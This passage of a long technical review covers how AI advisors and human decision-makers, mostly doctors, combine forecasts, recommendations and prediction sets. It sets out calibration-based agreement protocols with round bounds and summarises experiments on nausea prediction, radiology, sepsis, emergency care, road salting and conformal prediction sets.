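where the average is over the cases that reach round k. A Bayesian's forecast has to be right given the whole conversation, but this condition involves only the last two forecasts. The number of groups to check therefore stays manageable, especially as the advisor can sort the user's forecasts into narrow bands.

In the earlier example, a doctor sees that the patient is breathing easily, counts part of the evidence twice and lowers the advisor's 4% to 0.4%, when the right figure is 2.7%. An advisor that has learned from many such replies would now say 2.7%, because that is how often these patients turn out to have a clot. The advisor can make this correction even if the doctor isn't calibrated, but it helps only if she takes it into account.

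Collina and colleagues give an algorithm that converts any existing model into an advisor that approximately satisfies the condition, whatever the user does. The advisor's first forecast is the original model's, and its later forecasts are computed from the outcomes of past cases in which the user gave a similar reply in the same round. This takes little computation, but the advisor stops using the patient's own record after its first message.

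### An exchange of actions

Few doctors would want to state three probabilities in every round. In another version of the protocol, each side names only the action it thinks best. The two sides stop when each considers the other's action at most ε worse than its own.

The matching condition is conversation decision calibration. Like ordinary decision calibration, it groups cases by the speaker's best response, but it also separates them by the action that the other party has just named. Write f_k for the speaker's forecast in round k, which may remain private, and Y for the outcome recorded as 1 for the true illness and 0 for the others. For every pair of actions a and a′,

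E[(Y − f_k) · 1{the best response to f_k is a, and the other party has just named a′}] = 0.

With three actions, this means nine groups per round.

Suppose the doctor in the emergency department can check for the sign described earlier, which appears in half of the patients without a clot and 5% of those with one. The advisor doesn't see the sign, and the doctor doesn't see the forecast. Both reason perfectly and count a difference of up to 5 points of loss as agreement.

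| Advisor's forecast | Sign | Advisor | Doctor | Advisor | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/26/4 | Present | Admit | Antibiotics | Antibiotics | – |
| 70/26/4 | Absent | Admit | Admit | – | – |
| 50/20/30 | Present | Admit | Antibiotics | Admit | Admit |
| 50/20/30 | Absent | Admit | Admit | – | – |
| 70/30/0 | Either | Antibiotics | Antibiotics | – | – |

When the advisor says "admit", the doctor knows only that such patients have a 12.7% chance of a clot on average. If she sees the sign, she lowers this to 1.4% and replies "antibiotics", whose expected loss is 19.9, compared with 28.5 for admission. The advisor infers from her reply that the sign is present. For the patient with the 70/26/4 forecast, the chance of a clot falls to 0.4%, so the advisor switches to antibiotics and the conversation ends. For a patient with the 50/20/30 forecast, it falls only to 4.1%, so the advisor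 repeats "admit". The doctor realises that the original risk must have been high and agrees.

If the doctor follows the first recommendation, the average loss in the department is 19.9. If she acts on her own judgement after hearing it, the loss is 17.6. If she and the advisor finish the conversation, it is 16.7, the lowest possible with the forecast and the sign together. A doctor who received the three probabilities and applied Bayes' rule correctly would also reach 16.7 without any conversation. The only benefit of the exchange here is that she doesn't have to state, or even know, that the sign is ten times less likely with a clot.

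### How many rounds it can take

Collina and colleagues show that if both sides are conversation calibrated, they agree quickly in all but a small fraction δ of cases. Suppose the last forecast was v′ and the reply is v. Since the outcome occurs in a fraction v of these cases, replacing v′ with v reduces the average squared error by (v − v′)². If the two sides still disagree, their forecasts differ by at least ε, so the reduction is at least ε². While more than a fraction δ of conversations continue, the average error over all cases therefore falls by at least ε²δ per round. The error is at most 1 at the start and can't fall below 0, so this can continue for at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. The same argument shows that the final forecasts are more accurate on average than either side's first one.

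When the two sides exchange d probabilities, the squared errors can add up to d at the start, so the bound is d times larger. When they exchange actions, the proof instead tracks the average loss, which is a single number between 0 and 1 however many illnesses are possible, so the bound doesn't depend on d. Each time one side rejects the other's action, the replacement reduces the loss by more than ε on average. The bound is therefore 1/(εδ), where ε is no longer squared.

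| What they exchange | Limit on rounds | ε = 0.1, δ = 0.1 | ε = 0.005, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probability | 1/(ε²δ) | 1,000 | 400,000 |
| Three probabilities | 3/(ε²δ) | 3,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Actions | 1/(εδ) | 100 | 2,000 |

These are the simplified bounds. Allowing for imperfect calibration doubles those for probabilities and adds one round to the one for actions.

The rows are not directly comparable, because ε is a difference in probability when the parties exchange forecasts and a difference in loss when they exchange actions. In the emergency department, where the largest loss is 1,000 points, ε = 0.1 would be far too loose for both. Forecasts of 4% and 0.4% for a clot would count as agreement, and so would any two actions whose expected losses differ by less than 100 points. With that tolerance for actions, the conversation in the example would end before the doctor could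 object to "admit". The last column uses the example's 5-point tolerance, which treats all three rows roughly equally because changing the chance of a clot by half a percentage point changes the loss from sending a patient home by about 5 points.

All of these are worst-case limits. The example took at most four rounds against a limit of 2,000, so the limits are of little use for predicting how long a real conversation would last. They do show that naming actions scales better than stating forecasts when there are many possible outcomes.

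### What the theorem asks of the user

A Bayesian with a correct prior automatically satisfies both calibration conditions, so the conditions are weaker than the assumption they replace. But they still apply to the user. Among patients for whom the advisor recommends "admit" and the doctor answers "antibiotics", 1.4% have a clot, so her private estimates of the chance of a clot must average 1.4% for these patients. A doctor who treats every small probability as zero fails this test. The hospital can't directly check whether a doctor passes, because she states only the action.

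The guarantees also apply to long series of cases. If both sides use the algorithms in the paper, the number of cases needed to guarantee agreement on one probability is of order 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is a billion at ε = δ = 0.1. For actions, with three illnesses and three treatments, the number is about 66 million. Both figures leave out constant factors and are high partly because the theorems cover any sequence of cases, including one chosen to defeat the method. An ordinary stream of patients might need far fewer, but no emergency department could rely on the guarantee as it stands. Similar bounds apply to a single conversation only when both sides are Bayesians with the same correct prior.

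Exchanging actions also requires both sides to use the same table of losses. Suppose a patient assigns a missed clot a tenth of the loss that the department does. Her doctor hears "admit" and does not see the sign. With the patient's losses, antibiotics are still the best choice, with an expected loss of 24.0 against 26.8 for admission, so the doctor names them. An advisor using the department's losses assumes that the doctor saw the sign. If its forecast was 70/26/4, it lowers the chance of a clot to 0.4%, when the right figure is 7.3%, and agrees to antibiotics. The treatment suits this patient, but the advisor has mistaken her values for medical evidence.

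Exchanging probabilities avoids this mistake, because an honest estimate of the chance of a clot doesn't depend on anyone's losses. But it requires the user to express her judgement in numbers, and in the worst case it takes many more rounds. Neither version protects a user from an advisor that argues in bad faith, though competition among advisors might.

### Agreeing without pooling knowledge

Two parties can also agree too soon. Suppose a drug works if a patient has both of two genetic markers or neither, and fails otherwise. Each marker occurs independently in half of patients. The advisor sees one marker and the doctor sees the other, so each puts the chance of success at 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated and they agree immediately, although combining what they saw would tell them for certain whether the drug will work. Economists have known since 1982 that this can happen to perfect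 Bayesians.

Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, identify a "weak learning condition" that makes agreement more useful. It compares a class of joint models, which use both parties' information, with a class for each party whose models use only that party's information. The condition holds if, for every possible population of cases where some joint model predicts better than a constant guess, at least one party has a model that also does so, even if only slightly.

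It also requires more of each party during the conversation. In every group of cases defined by the last two forecasts, a party's forecasts must be at least as accurate as the best model in its own class. The advisor therefore has to keep using the patient's record after its first message, which the 2024 algorithm did not require. If both conditions hold, the final forecasts are in the long run as accurate as the best joint model, even though neither party sees the other's data.

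Linear models with bounded coefficients always satisfy the weak learning condition, so the guarantee for them needs no assumption about the patients. However, it is only as good as the best linear model. In the drug example, the best linear model using both markers also predicts 50% for everyone, so the guarantee still holds but is not useful. The same paper proves that this kind of argument needs a condition at least this strong.

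Having software combine one forecast from each side is simpler than an exchange but can lose information, even in linear problems. For example, suppose a blood test result rises with both an illness and a common painkiller. The advisor sees the result, but only the doctor knows which patients took the painkiller. Painkiller use alone doesn't help predict the illness, so her forecast is the same for every patient and adds nothing when software combines the two. If she hears the advisor's forecast first, she can correct it for the painkiller. This is the strongest theoretical argument for an exchange. It requires only that one side hear the other before answering, which may take far fewer rounds than the worst-case bounds allow.

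### Building a prediction set together

Both of these papers are entirely theoretical. A separate line of work uses prediction sets and drops the requirement that the user be calibrated. In the method of Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, the user speaks first. She proposes a set H of possible outcomes, and the advisor removes some, adds others and returns a joint set C. The method offers two guarantees, with limits h and m that the user chooses:

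Pr[Y is not in C, given that Y is in H] ≤ h

Pr[Y is in C, given that Y is not in H] ≥ 1 − m

In the first kind of error, which the paper calls counterfactual harm, the advisor removes a true outcome that the user had listed. The other guarantee, complementarity, requires the advisor to add the true outcome often enough when the user has missed it.

Noorani and colleagues prove that the smallest sets with both guarantees use two thresholds on the outcome's probability. The advisor keeps the user's outcomes that meet the first threshold and adds new ones that meet the second. It sets both by split conformal prediction, using past cases in which the user's set contained the truth for the first and past cases in which it didn't for the second. To recover 95% of missed diagnoses, the advisor needs at least 19 past cases that the doctor missed, or about 190 cases in total if she misses one in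 ten.

Suppose the advisor keeps an illness the doctor has listed if its probability is at least 2%, and adds an unlisted one only if its probability is at least 25%. For the patient with the 70/26/4 forecast, a doctor who proposes {viral} gets back {viral, bacterial}, and the worst-case rule leads to antibiotics. If she suspects a clot and proposes {viral, clot}, she gets back all three illnesses, and the rule leads to admission. Her suspicion keeps the clot on the list, and she doesn't have to say how likely it is. However, the limit on harm applies to the average over all illnesses, so a rare and dangerous one can account for most of the errors, as with ordinary prediction sets.

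The table shows how often the sets contained the truth and how many outcomes they listed on average in some of the experiments.

| Task | User's set | Advisor alone | Joint set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling very noisy photographs, user lists two labels | 80%, 2.00 | 91%, 1.65 | 90%, 1.49 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-5, user lists one illness | 71%, 1.00 | 91%, 1.76 | 91%, 1.59 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4o, user lists one illness | 71%, 1.00 | 88%, 4.64 | 90%, 2.84 |

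The joint sets were smaller than the advisor's own sets at about the same coverage, and the user's input helped most when the model was weak. But nobody interacted with the advisor in these tests. The photograph labels came from an existing collection of people's answers, and the "doctor" was a rule-based program that ranked illnesses for synthetic patients.

A doctor might change what she proposes once she knows that the advisor will edit it, so an online version of the method adjusts the thresholds after every case. It relaxes the relevant threshold after an error and tightens it slightly otherwise. Over a long run, the error rates approach their targets however her behaviour changes. This guarantee holds even if she starts listing every illness to be safe, but her set then carries no information and the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

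Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, extend the method to a full conversation. They object that agreement protocols treat the human and the AI as equals, when the human is accountable for the decision and chooses how long to keep talking. In each round, both sides can write whatever they like, and each also gives a set of possible answers. The user decides what counts as harm. She might require the advisor to keep the true answer whenever it is in her latest set, or only when she has listed it twice in a row. The two sides don't have to agree at the end.

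The multi-round limits apply to the share of all cases, so they are weaker than they may appear. If a doctor's sets miss the truth in 10% of cases, an advisor that never recovers the truth in those cases still meets a 10% limit on such failures. Only a limit below the doctor's own miss rate requires the advisor to help at all.

This paper includes an experiment in which crowd workers solved picture-based reasoning problems with the advisor, as well as simulated conversations about medical diagnoses. The error rates stayed at the chosen levels, and tightening or loosening the limits changed people's accuracy in predictable ways. These results support using the limits to steer a conversation, but the paper does not test whether people are conversation calibrated, which the agreement theorems require.

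## Do people decide better with probabilities or with recommendations?

The case for each format depends on assumptions about how people use it, which experiments can test. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where an "assistive" rule gives the doctor a probability and leaves the decision to her, while a "directive" rule suggests a test or treatment. Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019) note in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* that assistive rules rely on the assumption that accurate predictions lead to better decisions. Directive rules may also show the probability, so studies of "recommendations" often test the two together.

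The Ottawa Ankle Rule, which helps emergency doctors decide whether to X-ray an injured ankle, shows why a probability may not be enough. Before the rule, doctors ordered X-rays for many patients who had no fracture, even though most of the doctors already thought a fracture highly unlikely, so a low probability would have told them little new. The rule reduced the number of X-rays and the cost of care, and in one survey 70% of emergency clinicians in Canada and the UK said they used it frequently. These improvements are relative to ordinary practice, though, and a clearly presented probability might have achieved the same.

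### Nausea after surgery

*Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes two studies that tried both probabilities and recommendations in one hospital. The studies used a model that predicts whether a patient will have nausea or vomiting after an operation, from facts such as age, sex, smoking and the type of surgery. The model's published coefficients give a risk of about 77% for a 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke, has a history of such sickness and is staying in hospital for abdominal surgery under an inhaled anaesthetic. They give a risk of about 26% for a 60-year-old man who smokes, has no such history and is staying in hospital for a lower-risk operation under the same anaesthetic. The model was well calibrated for the hospital's patients but only moderately good at distinguishing those who would be sick from those who wouldn't, with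 an AUC of 0.68.

The first study was a randomised trial with 79 physicians in the anaesthesiology department of the University Medical Center Utrecht, who treated over 12,000 patients in two years. One group saw each patient's predicted risk on screen throughout the operation, with no suggestion about what to do, while the other group worked as usual. The physicians who saw the risks gave significantly more preventive drugs, but their patients were no less likely to be sick.

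Kappen and colleagues could not determine why, because the trial tested the model, the physicians and the drugs together. The model may have been too inaccurate, the physicians may still have given too few drugs to high-risk patients, or the drugs may have been less effective than expected. Physicians in the control group were also already giving more drugs to higher-risk patients, which left less for the model to improve.

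In the second study, the researchers added a recommendation, based largely on international guidelines, to the on-screen probability and compared the periods before and after the change. This time prescribing improved substantially and fewer patients were sick.

The two results suggest that the recommendation made the difference, but nobody randomised physicians between the two formats. Of the 42 attending physicians in the second study, 34 had taken part in the first trial and since received its results, which may have led them to prescribe more. Kappen and colleagues think the recommendation is the more plausible cause, because the changes in prescribing and in sickness both varied with the patient's predicted risk. But physicians who had read the trial's results and decided to take high-risk patients more seriously could have produced the same pattern. The second tool also still displayed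 the probability, so the study supports adding a recommendation to a probability but provides little evidence about replacing the probability with a recommendation.

Interviews and a survey of physicians in the first trial suggest how a recommendation might help. Using a percentage took effort, particularly for choices physicians usually make by intuition. They also had to weigh the percentage against things the model left out, such as the risk that a drug would disturb a patient's heart rhythm. Physicians with more pressing problems may also give nausea little attention, although patients find it very unpleasant.

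That last obstacle makes the result harder to interpret, because a guideline's recommendation includes a judgement about how much nausea matters. The second tool may have saved physicians some arithmetic, or it may have replaced the loss they assign to nausea with a higher one. Either would lead to more prescribing, but replacing their loss changes the values behind the decision, and whether that is an improvement depends on whose values should guide it.

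### Why radiologists gained nothing from accurate probabilities

In the Utrecht trial, a weak model or weak drugs could explain why patients did no better. Those explanations are less convincing for *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that measured the quality of diagnoses and used an AI more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. The 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with the AI's probabilities for various conditions, with the patient's clinical history, with both, or with neither. The AI was trained on about 250,000 X-rays but had no access to the clinical history. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

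Showing the radiologists the AI's probabilities did not improve their assessments on average, but showing them the clinical history did. The radiologists did move their estimates towards the AI's. Their assessments got better when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain.

Extra information can't make a perfect reasoner worse off, so the radiologists must have been combining it badly. Agarwal and colleagues fitted several models of how people update their beliefs, and in the best one the radiologists made two errors. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight, which the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same X-ray, like the doctor in the earlier example who counts the same blood test twice.

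An invented example shows how these errors can help in one case and do harm in another. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and estimates a 40% chance, and the AI also reports 40%. If the AI has picked up everything she has, the right answer is still 40%. In odds, both estimates are 2 to 3, which is 6 times the starting odds of 1 to 9. If she treats the AI's estimate as independent of hers but gives its evidence half weight, she multiplies her odds by the square root of 6 and arrives at 62%, which is further from the right answer than her estimate without the AI.

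Suppose the AI reports 95%, and its evidence again includes all of hers. The same faulty method takes her from 40% to 90%, which is much closer to the right answer. The AI's evidence is so strong that underweighting it and double counting her own cause only a small error.

Agarwal and colleagues show that AI assistance would still be useful if people's only mistake were giving it too little weight. This fits Whitmeyer's finding that people who underreact to information never do worse with it than without it. The harm comes from people treating overlapping evidence as independent.

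The researchers propose dividing the cases between radiologists and the AI. They calculate that, given the errors radiologists make, most patients are best diagnosed by a radiologist alone or by the AI alone. If radiologists learned to combine the AI's output with their own judgment correctly, many more patients should be diagnosed by a radiologist using the AI, so training could change this conclusion. No group received a recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether one would have worked better. A recommendation can also lead to double counting, because a doctor who is already inclined to treat may take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation. She also can't tell from "treat" alone how strong the AI's evidence was.

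### Physicians who improved on poor recommendations

A recommendation may be wrong, and a user who rejects it may still change her original plan. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied how physicians use imperfect advice about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The physician has to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

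Their AI finds the 100 past patients most similar to the current one, compares their death rates under twelve combinations of fluids and vasopressors, and recommends the combination with the lowest rate. This comparison could mislead in the same way as the forecasts of treatment effects described earlier, because physicians may have given some treatments mainly to less ill patients. On the records of 6,928 other patients, the AI's choices looked better overall than the treating clinicians' choices, but not for patients with many abnormal results or those whose plausible treatments differed widely.

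The experiment used six difficult cases of this sort. Each of 228 US critical care physicians saw four to six cases and chose one of 14 to 16 treatments for each. A panel of five specialists had already rated every treatment, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the panel's top rating. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one type of advice and withheld it in one randomly chosen case. Without advice, different physicians chose different treatments for the same patient, with an average of nearly eight treatments chosen per case.

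| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Advice naming the recommended treatment led to significantly better choices than advice listing options to avoid, with about twice the adjusted odds of an optimal decision (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.12). However, no type of advice differed significantly from no advice. Naming the recommended treatment came closest, with 1.69 times the odds of an optimal decision (p = 0.077). The researchers had originally planned to compare the panel's seven-point ratings instead of counting optimal choices. On those ratings, the advantage of naming the recommended treatment over giving no advice was smaller, with an odds ratio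 of 1.22.

More surprisingly, physicians with a recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself. Sivaraman and colleagues attribute this to "advice adaptation", in which a physician might, for example, accept the advice about fluids but change the vasopressors. They arranged the treatments in a grid of fluids against vasopressors, so that neighbouring treatments differ by one step in one of the two. When the recommendation was poor, physicians who received it chose one of its neighbours 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% for unaided physicians. These neighbours were far more likely to be optimal than treatments further away. When the recommendation was good, physicians who received it chose a neighbour only 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% for unaided physicians.

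When there are 14 or more treatments to choose from, a recommendation can move a physician to an option that is neither the advice nor her original plan. McLaughlin and Spiess's theory can't account for this behaviour because it covers a choice between only two actions.

Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that an unexpected recommendation prompted physicians to reassess the patient. The evidence for this is weak. Of the 158 participants who left comments, seven wrote that the AI had made them think harder, and five of those were in the recommendation group. The researchers also added the analysis of neighbouring treatments after collecting the data, and the increase under poor advice was not statistically significant by itself. With only six cases, the results depend heavily on where the best treatments happened to lie on the grid. Some physicians did follow the AI too readily. With advice,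 physicians chose the exact treatment the AI recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without advice, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

Physicians handled the less prescriptive formats less well, even though these should have left them more room to think. Those shown a list of options to consider moved towards the listed treatments whether the list was good or bad, and some were uncomfortable when it contained opposing treatments. Those shown a list of options to avoid tended to stay away from the listed treatments even when one of them was good. These lists had no coverage guarantee, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to prediction sets. The experiment also had no group that saw only probabilities, and its cases were chosen because the AI was weak on them.

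### Recommendations in an emergency

Recommendations might be most useful in an emergency, when doctors have little time to do calculations. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested this with 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other clinicians. The participants listened to reports on 12 simulated patients with serious injuries, based on past cases at a children's hospital. They had until 30 seconds after each report ended to decide whether the patient needed interventions such as a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

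Participants had no AI support for three patients. For another three, a screen summarised the findings during the report and highlighted abnormal ones. For the remaining six, the screen also displayed a recommendation and a risk prediction at the end of the report. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made three of every twelve wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With the summary alone they were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two displays was not significant either (odds ratio 1.44, interval 0.96 to 2.14). The study therefore shows that the full display helped, but not that the recommendation added anything to the summary. The risk prediction also appeared at the same time as the recommendation,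 so any added benefit could have come from either.

The timing of the answers gives further reason for doubt. Of the 408 decisions made with the full display, only 16 changed from wrong to right after the recommendation appeared. People gave about four in five of their final answers before then. Those early answers were 64% correct, compared with 55% or 56% at the same stage in the other two conditions, and the recommendation can't have caused that gap because people hadn't seen it yet. Some of the gap is an artefact, because a wrong early answer that someone later corrected counts as a late one. But counting the 16 corrected answers as early errors would only reduce the 64% to about 61%. The researchers also found no evidence that decisions were more accurate when the recommendation was right than when it was wrong.

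The clinicians disagreed about whether they wanted recommendations. While Mastrianni and colleagues were designing the display, a physician complained that a label such as "medium risk" left open the question "is it recommended, or is it not?" After the experiment, a surgeon objected to the recommendations because "many of these decisions are based on values and not data". Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations and twelve said they had ignored them. Several whose own decisions conflicted with a recommendation said it had made them think again, much as in the sepsis study.

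### A direct comparison with weather forecasts

Psychologists have compared probabilities and recommendations directly, though with students playing a computer game. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes an experiment in which 304 students managed a road maintenance company for 120 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, the company paid a $6,000 penalty. The best response is therefore to salt whenever the chance of freezing is above 1,000/6,000, or 16.7%. Students who managed their budgets well received a few real dollars.

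Every student saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. One group saw nothing else. A second also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a third saw it as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". A fourth also received a recommendation from a decision aid that accounted for the costs and the forecast's uncertainty. Later experiments in the series combined advice with a probability.

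LeClerc had good reason to expect the advice to help. In an earlier experiment with the same game, seeing the probability of freezing didn't help people when it was low but still high enough to justify salting. The hurried doctor who treats a 4% chance of a clot as nothing makes the same mistake. The decision aid avoids it by giving advice without showing the probability.

*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports that probabilities improved people's decisions and reduced the damage from less accurate forecasts. Advice alone did not improve decisions, and combining advice with probabilities worked best.

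In theory, the game is an ideal setting for advice. The decision aid used the same losses that the students faced, and the students had no private information, so anyone who followed the advice every night would have played optimally. If the students who received the advice did no better than those given only a temperature, they must often have gone against it.

A possible reason is that good advice often looked wrong. On half of the nights, the researchers used less accurate forecasts, with chances of freezing between 26% and 51%. The best advice on all 60 of those nights was to salt, but the chance of freezing averaged only 36%, so the salt turned out to be unnecessary nearly two thirds of the time. Students who saw only the advice may have concluded that the decision aid was unreliable, while those who saw "36%" could understand why salting was still sensible.

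The game was also well suited to probabilities. It had one uncertain event and one threshold, and students could learn the threshold over 120 attempts with immediate feedback. A physician choosing among 14 treatments for sepsis has none of these advantages. The experiment is good evidence that people may reject correct advice when they can't see the reason for it, but weaker evidence that busy professionals can work out the best action from a forecast.

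### Adding probabilities to an answer

If people do best with both, the designer needs to know how much a probability adds to a recommendation. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, using puzzles for which the recommendation is the AI's answer. Each condition had 20 people, who solved ten puzzles with an AI that was right about six of them.

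In visual puzzles where people had to find the missing part of a pattern, participants without help were right 24.6% of the time. Participants who saw the AI's answer were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time, depending on the format. Those who also saw the AI's probability for every possible answer scored highest, but the differences in accuracy between formats were not statistically significant. People who saw the probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 16.2% for those who saw a written explanation by a language model. That difference is large, but with so few participants, the test across all formats fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

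On logic questions from the American law school admission test, the probabilities made no apparent difference. Participants scored 47.0% with them and 48.5% with the answer alone, both below the AI's 60%. A written explanation by ChatGPT-5 raised the score to 72.5%. People can check an explanation of a verbal argument step by step, but they can't use a probability to locate a mistake.

People who saw the probabilities for the visual puzzles failed to use some of the information in them because, like the radiologists, they had trouble knowing when to defer to the AI. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to these people's answers, replacing an answer with the AI's first choice only if that choice was far enough ahead of its second. This would have raised the score from 60.5% to 69.5%, although the researchers devised the rule after the experiment and it might do less well on new puzzles.

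The experiments are small, and for the visual puzzles, different AI models supplied the advice in different conditions. The experiments also don't test the main use of probabilities in decision theory. A puzzle has no losses to weigh, so a probability can help people judge whether the AI's answer is correct but can't lead them to choose a safer action over the most likely answer. Everyone who saw the probabilities also saw the AI's answer, so the study can't show how people would do with probabilities alone.

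### The missing trial

The table shows which formats each study included. A study counts as including both if its recommendation came with a probability or risk prediction.

| Study | Neither | Probabilities alone | Recommendation alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea, randomised trial | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Nausea, before and after | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Radiologists | Yes | Yes | – | – |
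| Sepsis | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Emergency care | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Visual puzzles | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Logic questions | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Road salting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the two studies that gave professionals only probabilities, the advice changed what they did or believed but did not improve results on average. Results did improve in both studies that gave professionals a recommendation together with a risk prediction, though neither study isolated the recommendation's effect. A recommendation alone did not significantly improve the physicians' choices in the sepsis cases or the students' choices about salting. The evidence therefore favours giving people both and provides little reason to withhold the probability. It doesn't establish which is better for someone who can have only one.

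To settle that for professionals, researchers would have to randomise them among all four formats, using the same model, and follow what happens to their patients. They would need to randomise doctors instead of patients, because a doctor who has seen many predictions may become better at estimating the risk for patients without one. But in Kappen and colleagues' Utrecht trial, 79 physicians were too few to make the groups alike. In the group with predictions, 38% of patients went home the same day, compared with 27% in the control group, and patients who go home the same day are much less likely to be sick. Comparing four formats would take many more doctors, or a design in which each doctor works with and without the advice at different times.

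The trial would also have to measure success differently. The diagnosis, treatment, salting and puzzle experiments each scored everyone against a single standard, such as an expert panel's ratings, a fixed penalty or a correct answer. A physician who rejected the panel's favourite treatment because she gave more weight to its side effects would be scored as wrong. None of these experiments gave participants different losses to test whether they could all use the same forecast well.

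## Do people decide better with a shortlist?

In the sepsis experiment, physicians who saw a list of two or three options did no better than unaided physicians, but those lists were not guaranteed to contain the best treatment. Researchers have also tested lists with measured coverage, mostly by asking people online to label photographs or text.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users of a shortlist. An "expert verifier" picks the right label whenever the set contains it, so her accuracy equals the coverage, the share of sets that contain the right label. A "random guesser" picks a label from the set at random. With 95% coverage and four labels in every set, the verifier is right 95% of the time and the guesser 24%.

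Real people should fall somewhere between. Write c for the coverage, r for the chance that a user picks the right label when it is in the set, and u for her accuracy without help. If she always chooses from the set, her accuracy is c × r, so the set helps her only if

c × r > u.

A longer set raises c but tends to lower r, because she has more wrong labels to reject. A hard case lowers u, which leaves more room for the set to help, but it may also lower r if she can't tell the labels in the set apart.

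### Sets that shrink when the model is sure

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people and three tasks. Each participant identified which of 20 everyday objects was in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, chose one of ten emotions for a Reddit comment, or sorted a name in a Wikipedia sentence into one of 20 types, such as athlete or company. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set, whose size varies with the model's uncertainty.

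The researchers chose the conformal threshold so that both kinds of list had about the same coverage. Participants saw the coverage figure but not the model's ranking or probabilities, and they learned the correct answer after each response. The last two columns of the table give the improvement in accuracy from conformal sets, measured in standard deviations between participants.

| Task | Coverage, three labels | Coverage, conformal | Average conformal size | Gain over three labels | Gain over no help |
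|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Emotions | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Names | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

All six gains were statistically significant. In the emotion task, participants were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. The conformal sets had slightly lower coverage, so the gain must have come from participants choosing better within the set. When the right emotion was in the set, participants picked it at most 64% of the time with conformal sets and 59% with three labels. A verifier would have scored over 90% with either kind of set.

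Shorter sets probably explain much of this. In a follow-up, another 50 people did the emotion task with conformal sets from the same model. These sets had the same target coverage but were longer, averaging 2.77 labels, and people's accuracy was 56.9%. They did about as well as the original group on sets of the same size, but they saw fewer single-label sets, on which people are most accurate. The roughly two-point difference in accuracy is small for groups of this size, and Cresswell and colleagues report no significance test for it.

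A one-label set is much the same as a recommended answer, and the trial had no group that saw only the model's top label. That label was right for 67.2% of the comments and 91.1% of the names, so participants in both tasks would have done better by copying it than they did with sets. People beat the model only in the object task, where the photographs were deliberately taken from awkward angles that made the objects harder to recognise for the model than for people.

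Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying the size of the sets also helps people judge when to trust them. Participants chose from the conformal set in 95%, 92% and 99% of cases, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. With three labels, the figures were two points higher for objects and emotions. But similar overall rates don't show that people chose a label outside the set when the set was wrong.

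Sets also didn't help with every kind of object. The model was poor at recognising bandages, batteries and buckets, and people with its sets tended to do worse on these than people without help. Marginal coverage is an average over all cases, so it can be high even when coverage for some classes is low. A verifier's accuracy on a class equals the coverage for that class. In the simulations in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, a different way of scoring labels raised accuracy for the worst-served classes and lowered it only slightly for the best-served.

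### Easy, hard and unfamiliar images

An earlier experiment by Babbar and colleagues compared prediction sets with single predictions, but it had only 15 people in each group and found a negligible difference in accuracy. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people for *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. Each participant labelled 16 photographs, choosing among 1,000 possible labels with the help of a search tool, and earned 25 cents for each correct answer. A quarter saw no predictions. The others saw either the model's top label with its probability, its top ten labels with their probabilities, or a 95% conformal set, which listed labels from most to least likely but without probabilities.

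The researchers distorted 12 of each person's 16 photographs with blur, snow or frost, which made them unlike the model's training images. They also sorted the photographs by how well the model did on them and by the size of the prediction set.

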